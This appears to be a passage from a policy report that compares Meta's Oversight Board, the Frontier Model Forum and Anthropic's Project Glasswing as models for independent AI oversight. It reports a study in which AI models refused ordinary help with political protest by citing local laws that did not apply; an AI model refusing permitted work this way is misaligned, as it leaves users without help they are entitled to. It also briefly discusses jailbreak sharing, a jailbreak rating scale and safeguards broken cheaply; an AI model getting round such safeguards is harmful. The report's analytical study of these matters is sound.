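Meta chose the board's four original co-chairs, who then worked with it to choose the other original members. The board now selects new members itself, and the trustees formally appoint them. Meta's *oversight board facts* states that the company cannot fire members, and that its employees, their spouses and former employees cannot serve. The board had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026). On paper, the board is much more separate from Meta than INPO's board of utility executives is from the companies it oversees.

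### How a case becomes a ruling

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process can appeal a decision on Facebook, Instagram or Threads to the board, and Meta can also refer cases. The board chooses which cases to hear. Its members then decide whether Meta's decision was consistent with the company's policies, values and human rights commitments. Meta must carry out the ruling unless doing so could break the law.

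The board can attach recommendations about Meta's policies to a ruling. Meta must respond to the recommendations but can reject them. The board can also write an advisory opinion on a broad policy question, but only if Meta asks for one, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* points out.

Two rulings from September 2026 show how the board's powers work together. The first concerned a video that used AI to imitate a Scottish politician's face and voice and attribute to him a remark about refugees that he never made. Meta left it up, arguing that none of its trusted partners had flagged it and that it did not directly interfere with voting. The second concerned a television interview about menstrual health that someone had manipulated to ridicule a Muslim activist. Meta had automatically closed both the complaint and the appeal. The board ordered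 Meta to remove both videos, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026).

The board also recommended that Meta broaden its rules on manipulated images and use signs of AI manipulation to decide which complaints to review first. Bell's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (2026) quotes the board's verdict on the existing rules. The binding orders covered two videos, but the recommendations, which Meta had 60 days to answer, could affect a vast number of future videos.

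### Donald Trump's suspension

On 7 January 2021, the day after rioters stormed the US Capitol, Meta indefinitely suspended Donald Trump's Facebook and Instagram accounts. Two weeks later it referred the decision to the board, which had not yet published a ruling.

On 5 May, the Oversight Board agreed that Trump had broken the rules by praising the rioters, but found that an "indefinite" suspension was itself against the rules. It left the suspension in place and declined to choose a penalty for Meta. Meta had six months to write a policy or set a time limit. The Columbia Journalism Review cited a Vanity Fair article in which people who knew Zuckerberg predicted that he would do nothing for the time being.

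In June 2021 Meta set Trump's suspension at two years, after which it would assess whether he still posed a risk to public safety. In January 2023 it announced that he could return, with heavier penalties for new violations, and it restored his accounts the following month.

The board's ruling led Meta to replace Trump's open-ended suspension with one of fixed length and explain how it would decide what came next. But Meta still made the most important decision, whether Trump should return, under criteria it had written itself. A similar board could usefully force an AI developer to say when it would withhold a model, but the developer might still decide whether those conditions applied.

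### What the figures count

The usual measures of the board's record come from the board or its members.

| Measure | Figure | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions issued | More than 200 | Yoshino and Lemos, July 2026 |
| Recommendations made | More than 300 | Yoshino and Lemos, July 2026 |
| Recommendations adopted at least in part | About 75 percent | The board, cited by Yoshino and Lemos |
| Recommendations implemented or in progress | 60 percent | The board's home page, September 2026 |

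By Engadget's account, the 75 percent covers recommendations that led Meta to agree to at least some changes, while the percentage on the Oversight Board's home page covers those Meta has carried out or started. The gap may mean that Meta agrees to more than it delivers, but the home page may also be out of date, since it gives a lower total of "250+" recommendations. Both percentages count a clearer sentence in a rulebook the same as a change in how Meta treats millions of posts.

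The home page does not give the number of times the board has overturned Meta. That number would be hard to interpret, because the board looks for difficult or doubtful decisions, and Meta sometimes reverses itself as soon as the board takes up a case.

The board reviews very few of the millions of requests it receives, and a ruling can take months. Meta had given it more than $280 million by April 2026, or roughly $1.4 million for each published decision. That figure overstates the cost of a ruling because the money also pays for recommendations and research. An AI body that examined models at the board's pace could not keep up with new releases.

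### The policy changes of January 2025

Less than two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and rolled back hate-speech rules that protected immigrants and LGBTQ users. It also stopped proactively looking for many kinds of prohibited posts. Zuckerberg reportedly made the changes with a small group of advisers. Nobody consulted the board. According to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*, the board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure".

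The board used the powers it had to respond to Meta's new rules. Paolo Carozza, a law professor and board member who later became co-chair, told Engadget that members deliberately delayed four pending hate speech cases so they could question Meta about the rules. In April the board published decisions in 11 cases and asked Meta to examine how the changes affect human rights, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*.

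Meta made few concessions. The board had asked it to remove the word "transgenderism" from its hate-speech policy, and Meta replied that it was still "assessing feasibility". It declined to commit to three other recommendations, according to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*. One was to identify how the changes might harm LGBTQ people, reduce those risks and publish regular reports on its progress.

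The end of fact-checking was even harder for the board to challenge. Carozza explained that the issue did not come up in ordinary appeals about posts, and the board could not issue an advisory opinion on its own initiative. Meta later consulted the board about extending Community Notes, in which users write corrections to posts, beyond the United States. In March 2026 the board said it "neither endorses nor opposes" the expansion but advised Meta to keep its fact-checking partnerships outside the US, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'*. FinanzNachrichten's *Meta* (2026) reported that by September Meta was planning to test the system in 16 South American countries.

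Meta kept its promise to obey rulings on posts throughout this episode, but that promise did not cover its most important decisions. An AI developer could similarly let a board judge individual complaints about a chatbot while keeping for itself the decision to train a more dangerous model.

### What the board can see

The board also depends on Meta for much of its information. In the Trump case it asked the company 46 questions, and Meta declined to answer seven, including some about whether the design of its platforms had amplified Trump's posts. Later in 2021 the board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a programme that gives selected accounts extra human review before Meta acts against their posts.

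Meta then asked for an advisory opinion on cross-check. In response to the opinion, it promised to make its lists of public-interest accounts "as inclusive as possible" and to distinguish them, where it could, from accounts it protected for business reasons.

Those lists became important again in October 2026, when Meta's automated systems removed accounts linked to the "No Kings" movement as activists prepared for nationwide protests against Trump's policies. A Meta spokesman blamed a spike in one account's "reading" behaviour and apologised. The board said the accounts should have been in cross-check, which would probably have prevented the error. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Meta had neglected its promise or just missed these accounts, but the episode shows that Meta's acceptance of a recommendation can have little practical effect.

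The board has repeatedly asked for data that would settle such questions. After Brazil's 2022 election, it called on Meta to set benchmarks for its election work and publish the results. IANS's *Oversight board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* reported that four years later Meta still published only broad statistics, such as how many accounts it had removed, and not how well its enforcement worked. The lack of data is becoming more serious as Meta hands more moderation to AI. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* accepts that AI could reduce wrongful removals, but calls for more data, published assessments and independent oversight during the change.

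Brazil's top electoral court had stronger powers over Meta than the board did. The week the board issued its statement on the failures, the court doubled a daily fine on Meta for not complying with an order about how its platforms display political content.

### Paying for the board after 2028

An irrevocable trust protects the money already in it but does not oblige the company to add more. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts, and staff expected another round of layoffs. People familiar with the matter also said Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board.

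A Meta spokesperson told Engadget that the company had committed to funding the board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed". Engadget's source said Meta had so far paid only half of a reduced payment for 2028. On 28 May the board announced another $13 million in funding. Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that the money would secure the board's operations through 2028, and that Meta had renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases to the board and respond publicly to its recommendations.

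The sum is less than half of one year's funding at the minimum rate promised in 2024, and it leaves open what happens in 2029. There is no obvious sign that the uncertainty has made members timid, since they sharply criticized Meta in September and October, after the new money came. But a company can weaken its overseer without influencing any rulings, by letting the staff shrink until the board hears fewer cases.

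Yoshino and Lemos ask for irrevocable funding, but the board's experience suggests that this is not enough. An AI body would be safer if several developers funded it under a fixed formula and each had to give several years' notice before it stopped paying. Fees required by law, like FINRA's, would be safer still.

### The dispute over AI companies

Working for other companies would give the board another source of income. According to Engadget, the board began talks with Meta in late 2025 about changing its governing documents to allow this. A source said that some AI companies had privately signalled they were open to working with the board, though Carozza described its discussions with them as "really preliminary". By April 2026 Meta had not said whether it would agree to the change.

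Meta had once promoted the idea that the board could serve other social media platforms, and had encouraged it to find more funding. It had also readily changed the documents when the board's trust wanted to fund a separate organisation to settle content disputes in Europe. AI companies are a more awkward case because Meta competes with them. For more than five years, Meta officials have briefed board members on confidential details of its moderation systems. Any company would worry about those people advising its competitors, so the worry is not necessarily an excuse for restricting the board.

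The May funding announcement did not resolve the matter. Carozza wrote that the board would share its lessons with AI developers but did not mention any change to the documents. The board has since done work that doesn't require another company's agreement. In July it published tests of ten AI models, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, which it said had played no part in the research. It asked the models to help with political criticism of various governments, for example by writing protest materials.

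The models were less likely to support protest against governments that restrict speech. They often cited local laws as a reason to refuse, although the researchers were working in Australia, where those laws did not apply. This is a useful finding about Meta's own industry, published by a board that Meta pays for. But Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* pointed out that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the board, and that the board had no formal way to influence the developers whose models it had tested.

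Members continued to make the case for independent AI oversight in the autumn. Suzanne Nossel, who has argued that Anthropic's Claude needs oversight similar to the board's, drew on her time on the board in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026), an essay on what effective AI oversight would require. On 1 October the board published an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the letter argued that overseers must be diverse, must not work in isolation and must be independent of the companies they oversee. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (Oversight Board, 2026) announced research the same day to guide the whole technology industry on moderating posts with language models.

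The members have an interest in finding new clients, though that does not make their advice wrong. The dispute suggests that an overseer meant to serve a whole industry should not need one company's permission to work with another. It should also set its rules on confidential information before the first company shares any.

### Yoshino and Lemos's requirements beside Hall's conditions

Yoshino and Lemos draw on their experience as board members to set out requirements for AI oversight. The overseers must be independent, with secure funding, the power to bind the company and control over their own membership. They must also be representative, and should come from many regions and cultures because AI affects people across borders.

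The second requirement is a set of standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience. Yoshino and Lemos would accept company-written standards, such as a charter or an AI "constitution", if the company had committed to them in advance. They would also accept international human rights law, which the board uses alongside Meta's own rules. The third requirement is transparency. The body should publish its decisions and reasoning, and the company should respond in public. Publication lets outsiders criticise the reasoning, and the decisions become precedents for later cases.

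| | Hall | Yoshino and Lemos | Meta's board in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Independent people with real expertise | Independent people from many regions | Outside experts, mostly on speech and human rights |
| Standards | Tests that developers know in advance | Rules beyond the company's convenience | Meta's changeable rules, plus human rights law |
| Transparency | Not one of the four conditions | Public decisions, methods and responses | Published rulings, but limited data from Meta |
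| Cost of staying out | Essential | Not among the requirements | None for other companies |
| Broad membership | Essential | Not among the requirements | One company |
| Outside authority | Regulators, insurers or courts | Legislation alongside the body | No regulator enforces its rulings |

The lists differ mostly because they address different problems. Yoshino and Lemos ask how to restrain a company that has agreed to oversight, whereas Hall also asks why its competitors would agree. An AI board could satisfy all three of Yoshino and Lemos's requirements and still lose its only member to a competitor with no board. Yoshino and Lemos say that legislation is necessary, but they treat it as separate baseline regulation and do not say who would make a company obey its board.

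Their requirement for external standards fills a gap in Hall's conditions, but events in January 2025 suggest that it should be stricter. Meta rewrote its hate-speech rules that month while the board had hate-speech cases open. An independent board is much less useful if the company can change the rules during a case. A stricter requirement would make an AI developer give notice before it weakened a standard, and would apply the old standard to any model already under review.

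### Critics and replies

Some critics were calling for members to resign before the board had heard any cases. In July 2020, a coalition of civil rights, environmental and press-freedom groups urged the board's American members to resign unless Meta let them act quickly on voter suppression and climate denial, according to Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (2020). After Meta changed its policies in January 2025, a coalition of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and other groups called for the whole board to resign. In a letter quoted by Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*, the coalition said Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight".

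*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, objects that the board's decisions resemble court judgments but technically bind no one, and that the board interprets human rights law without any mandate from the states that made it. The article calls the board a "made-up body that exists at the whim of its creator" but acknowledges that its rulings have real effects.

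Members concede part of this. Yoshino and Lemos call the board "a work in progress". In *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, the board admits that Meta has not always got things right or liked being told when it was wrong, and urges all platforms to accept some form of independent oversight. After January 2025, Carozza replied that members could use their open cases to get more information from Meta and make it public.

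The members' case for staying is stronger than the critics' case for resigning. If the members quit, users would lose the rulings and the public would lose Meta's written replies, with no obvious gain. The critics would be right if the board's existence led governments to leave Meta alone because they thought someone was already dealing with the problem. That does not seem to have happened in October 2026. Senator Chris Murphy called the removal of the No Kings accounts "outrageous" and wanted it on a list of matters for Congress to investigate, and the Brazilian court kept fining Meta.

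### From posts to models

Yoshino and Lemos accept that the technical questions in AI are different, but think the problem of restraining private power is fundamentally the same. An AI body could copy much of the board's design, including its separate trust, its ban on company employees, its published reasoning and the company's duty to reply.

Meta's compliance with the board's rulings on posts is weak evidence that an AI developer would obey a ruling against one of its models. Restoring or removing a post costs Meta almost nothing, so the company could lose every case without much harm to its business. A ruling against an AI model might delay a product that had cost billions of dollars to develop. Developers may also refuse to give an oversight body that power in the first place.

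Another difficulty is that the board usually acts after Meta has made its decision. This is tolerable when the board can restore a deleted post, though even then a remedy can come too late, as it would for activists who regain their accounts only after a protest. With AI the damage may be permanent. A developer can withdraw a model from its own service, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded or undo an attack carried out with the model's help. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett treats Meta's board as an example of an AI ethics board, but the dangers he considers include the failure of AI systems that control nuclear power plants. An overseer for risks like these would need to review models before release and be able to order a short delay while it investigated.

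The evidence would also be harder to assess. Board members can watch a fake video of a politician and judge it against a written rule, but reading a few of a model's answers would not tell them whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The board's July study needed only ordinary questions. A serious test of dangerous abilities may require access to a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and specialists who can tell whether the model refuses because it lacks the ability or because it was trained to refuse. Lawyers and human rights experts could still weigh the results and decide what risk is acceptable. But without their own technical staff and a right to test the model directly, they would have to rely on the developer to report evidence against itself.

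## The Frontier Model Forum and the developers' voluntary commitments

The companies that build frontier models supply the Frontier Model Forum with the technical knowledge that Meta's Oversight Board lacks. They also fund the Forum and fill its board. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Three of the founders now plan a separate standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information.

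### Six members and a small budget

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the usual category for trade associations. According to its *Our mission* page, members fund it through fees and oversee it through their representatives, and it does not lobby. It does advise governments, and its *Publications* page lists responses to several federal consultations and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026.

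The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts its revenue at $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. The 2025 figure is less than 3 percent of INPO's budget. All six members of the Forum's board come from the industry, one from each company, and at least four work in policy or public affairs. In their 2023 joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the Forum's current account of its governance mentions only the operating board.

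To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing them, support outside evaluations, and have a review process that can delay a release. The Forum's *Membership* page also lists a commitment to fund its safety work for at least three years. A model counts as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company can qualify even if it trails the leaders.

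Even so, the Forum still had only six members in May 2026. No Chinese developer was a member, nor were xAI and Nvidia, although both have published safety frameworks.

### What the members share

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists them as flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities such as helping to make biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security.

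According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid. The Forum says this helped members make their models safer. That is plausible, since a technique that works on one company's model may work on another's, but the update gives no figures showing outsiders how much safer the models became.

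The agreement is the Forum's clearest members-only benefit, but the Forum plans to pilot sharing with other frontier companies. That would protect more people, though it would also give those companies less reason to join. The Forum could reduce this problem by asking them for something in return, such as support for outside evaluations, which it already expects from members.

Government plays a much smaller part in this arrangement than in INPO's. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report to regulators. INPO makes a similar argument but still has to alert the NRC to unreported violations, whereas the Forum is only exploring what it might share with governments.

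Members also use the Forum for a more commercial purpose. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using it to detect Chinese competitors that train cheaper imitations on the outputs of American models. OpenAI confirmed its participation and has accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. The imitations are a real safety concern because they may lack the original's safeguards, but they also threaten revenue, and US officials put the losses at billions of dollars a year. Companies cooperate most readily on precautions that pay for themselves, as they did with accident prevention under Responsible Care.

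The Forum's research funding probably does more for people outside the industry. Its founders and several philanthropists set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grantee, SecureBio, built a 322-question test of how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Developers, regulators and academics can all use it. But the fund has become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund until announcing in 2025 that the institute would close, and the Forum now runs the fund itself.

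### Outside testing on the developers' terms

By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the most relevant of these to oversight, describes how members use outside assessors.

Assessors can review a developer's work. If a model scores just below the threshold for a dangerous ability, for example, they can rerun the test or check whether it measures the right thing. They can also choose their own methods, including trying to break the model's safeguards as an attacker would. The report's other category is "supplementation", in which outside specialists design tests for the developer's internal use. This can be valuable, especially in biology, but it is closer to consultancy than oversight.

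The report openly acknowledges practical difficulties. Few organisations can do the work, their results are hard to compare without common technical standards, and reviewers who only read documents learn how safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they perform. But the report demands little of developers. It describes current practices "rather than prescribed standards" and lets developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they should test. It even allows a company's own staff to do some of these assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. A developer could commission one narrow check after releasing a model without contradicting anything in the report.

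In November 2026 the Forum moved closer to a common standard by introducing a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help cyberattackers. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws. The scale combines how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to find and to use. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, which is the right first check. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets no deadline for fixing a severe jailbreak and no score at which a developer must withdraw a model.

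The Forum's published rules give it no power to inspect a member, order a test, delay a release or impose a fine. It could presumably expel a company, but its membership page lists no penalty for a member that stops meeting the entry criteria.

### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

Developers' record on earlier promises gives some idea of how well they keep them without penalties. In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on these commitments, using what the companies had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. In the published version, OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and the average was 54 percent.

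Companies scored especially badly on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score for this commitment was 17 percent in an earlier version of the study. The low score doesn't prove that security was poor, because companies have good reasons to keep their defences private, and a researcher relying on public disclosures cannot distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. An assessor with confidential access could tell them apart, which is a good argument for having one.

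The promises made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are easier to check. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would test for severe risks and respond to them. By December 2025 only twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight of the 20 had not kept the promise. None of the twelve was Chinese. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had itself proposed such frameworks.

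All six Forum members were among the twelve companies that published frameworks, which is a modest point in the Forum's favour. Membership can't explain all of the frameworks, though, because xAI, Nvidia and several other non-members published them too. METR found measures to protect model weights in 11 of the frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon is a Forum member, but its framework had no conditions for halting development.

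These counts describe what companies wrote, and a company with a good framework can still have poor safety practices. *Wrapping up 2025*, from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades developers, says that developers' safety practices fall short of emerging standards despite their public commitments. A company can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did two months after METR's count.

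### Anthropic's pause pledge

METR counted Anthropic's earlier policy among the eight that set conditions for halting development. Under the version that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause when its protections are inadequate and it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses alone, less careful developers set the pace. This is an unusually severe free-rider problem, because a lone pause may not reduce the danger at all, whereas a chemical company that cuts its emissions reduces pollution even if its competitors do nothing.

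Suppose Anthropic pauses for three months before releasing a model with a dangerous ability, and its nearest competitor carries on without adequate protections. If Anthropic is six months ahead, the pause delays the ability's arrival by three months, and Anthropic still releases first. If it is one month ahead, the pause delays the ability's arrival by only one month, and Anthropic then spends two months behind. If it has no lead, the pause causes no delay. There is therefore a reason for the new condition, which keeps the promise to pause in the cases where a pause would do the most good and set Anthropic back the least.

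Anthropic itself decides whether the condition applies, just as it interprets its own constitution. A lead is also hard to measure, because public rankings differ on who is first and outsiders can't be sure what a company has yet to release. In a close race, Anthropic could nearly always say in good faith that its lead was too small.

The reasoning also fails if every developer follows it. If each pauses only when it is well ahead, no developer in a close race will pause, even if all of them would prefer a joint pause to carrying on. Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone would achieve little, but its argument better supports a promise to pause if named competitors do the same and to let an outsider judge whether they have.

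The Forum would be a natural place to negotiate a joint pause, since it includes most of Anthropic's main American competitors. Judging by their titles, none of its 18 issue briefs is about one. Antitrust law may be part of the reason, since an agreement between competitors to hold back products is legally riskier than sharing jailbreaks. The companies would want assurances like those the FTC gave the advertising programme. xAI and the Chinese developers could also undermine a pause by carrying on.

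Anthropic's retreat does not appear to have broken any Forum rule. The entry criteria require a review process that can delay or suspend a model's deployment, but they do not require a member to stop developing a model. The Forum still listed Anthropic as a member in May.

### The Forum against Hall's four conditions

| Condition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment | Not met | Company officials fill the board, and developers choose their own assessors |
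| Cost of staying out | Barely met | Outsiders miss shared warnings but lose no customers, insurance or legal protection |
| Broad membership | Partly met | Six large companies belong, but xAI and the Chinese developers do not |
| Outside authority | Not met | The Forum issues no findings against members for an agency, insurer or court to act on |

The Forum scores poorly partly because its founders set it up to share information, support research and identify good practice, not to regulate. It has made reasonable progress on all three with very little money. But legislators would be mistaken to treat membership as evidence that someone is supervising the six companies.

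California's SB 53 provides some outside authority by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The companies still write the frameworks themselves, so the Forum could set a minimum standard for them.

The Forum could start by turning its entry criteria into continuing obligations. An outside assessor could check each member every year and publish the result, and a company that failed could lose access to shared information until it fixed the problem. This would need no new law. It would also expose differences between members that are now hidden. When the research group FAR.AI tested four companies' safeguards for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, but testers broke those on the model from Google, another founding member, for less than $300.

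## Project Glasswing: turning one company's group into an open consortium

The members of the Frontier Model Forum warn one another about dangers, but each still decides alone what to do with a dangerous model. Anthropic faced that decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be exceptionally good at breaking into software. It did not release the model to the public, but offered it to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers had anything similar. Hall called this arrangement, Project Glasswing, the most robust attempt so far at self-governance for frontier models. His four conditions come from an article about how to turn Glasswing into a real oversight body.

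### What Anthropic set up

Anthropic's launch announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using it and gave $4 million in cash to groups that support open-source software, on which most commercial products depend.

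The model found a flaw, unnoticed for 27 years, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic published these figures itself, but outsiders checked some of the model's findings from a separate scan of open-source projects. Security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. Alex Stamos, a prominent security expert, called the project "really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

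On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before joining, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

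### Using a model and overseeing its developer

Hall writes in Free Systems that Anthropic recruited the participants "to test and vet the model before public release". According to the launch announcement, however, their job was to run the model on their own software, fix what it found and share lessons with one another where they could. A bank that uses Mythos to search its payment system learns much more about that system than about whether the model would help a criminal, or whether Anthropic's safeguards would prevent that.

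The participants also had no vote on when Anthropic should release a similar model to the public. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. On 9 June it announced Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for the public, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported. The two statements are compatible, because Fable 5 used a cruder safeguard than the precise ones Anthropic had said it needed, blocking security work that could also help attackers. But Anthropic alone decided that this safeguard was good enough.

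On 12 June the White House barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using Fable 5 or a related, more restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They stayed offline for nearly three weeks. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) attributes the order to a security vulnerability that the White House had flagged, though Anthropic disputed its seriousness.

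An independent body could have helped here by examining the vulnerability and telling both sides how bad it was. Glasswing had about 200 participants by then, including some of the world's best security companies, but it had no procedure for asking them for such an assessment.

### What became of the third-party body

Anthropic's launch announcement says that in the medium term "an independent, third-party body" bringing together companies and public agencies might be the ideal home for "these large-scale cybersecurity projects". Its scope would have been cybersecurity, so even this body would not have judged Anthropic's models. Hall read more into the company's plans, citing reporting by the journalist Alex Heath as a sign that Anthropic was apparently considering something broader and more permanent.

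By mid-November, Anthropic's Glasswing page still described the third-party body only as a possibility. Meanwhile, the project had moved closer to the company. A notice of 6 October says that existing members will transfer to the top tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals access to its models with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company reviews applicants for that tier with the US government and may narrow or withdraw anyone's access. The government's role is an outside check on who can use the models, but it gives members no more influence over Anthropic than they had before.

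An independent body did take on some of the repair work. On 25 June the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, which coordinates fixes for flaws in open-source software. Before Akrites, several organisations could find the same flaw separately and overwhelm the software's maintainers, often volunteers, with duplicate reports. Akrites has a shared response team and a single process for disclosing flaws, and it will maintain important software that nobody else looks after. Anthropic is a founding member and later listed Akrites among the efforts it had supported through Glasswing.

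OpenAI is also a founding member of Akrites, eleven weeks after Project Glasswing launched without it. This is modest evidence for Hall's view that rivals would join more readily if Anthropic were not in charge. But Akrites asks much less of its members than an oversight body would, because it repairs software they all depend on and its launch announcement gives it no role in judging their models.

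In July the White House (2026) also announced Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws. Anthropic said it would take part, but the administration has not named the participating companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Hand-picked participants and a competing programme

One week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI announced its own expansion of access in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The company promised to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and introduced a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about security work. OpenAI said its mechanisms "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn't". Hall quotes this passage and took it as a criticism of Anthropic's hand-picked group.

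The two companies' approaches differed, but less than the wording suggests. Individuals could verify their identity on OpenAI's website, and the company promised objective criteria. But the permissive model went first to a limited set of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Its successor also began as a limited preview in May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Both companies therefore decided which defenders got the strongest tools, which is why Axios called them kingmakers.

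OpenAI reported that it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British governments' testing institutes to evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards, which is closer to oversight. The British institute also tested Mythos Preview and found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. The two institutes did more to assess the models than the much larger groups of companies using them.

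Anthropic has not answered OpenAI's criticism directly, but it has explained why it restricts access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from letting someone instruct the model freely, and that a customer who receives only a finished patch has much less scope for misuse. Anthropic therefore began putting Mythos 5 inside security products in August. In October it extended its verification programme, which had covered only Opus and Sonnet models, to Mythos 5.1. It aims to decide applications within seven business days.

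This is a good argument for controlling access to a model that can write working attacks, but not for giving that control to the company that sells the model. Refusing a security firm access may be prudent, but it can also protect a favoured partner from competition, and outsiders can't tell which has happened if Anthropic keeps its reasons private. Madhavi Singh also warns that the group could become a front for an illegal cartel.

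The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, and individual open-source maintainers could apply for free access. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the foundation's chief executive, Zemlin (2026), welcomed this because advanced security tools had previously gone to organisations with large budgets. Anthropic also channelled $2.5 million of its donations through the foundation.

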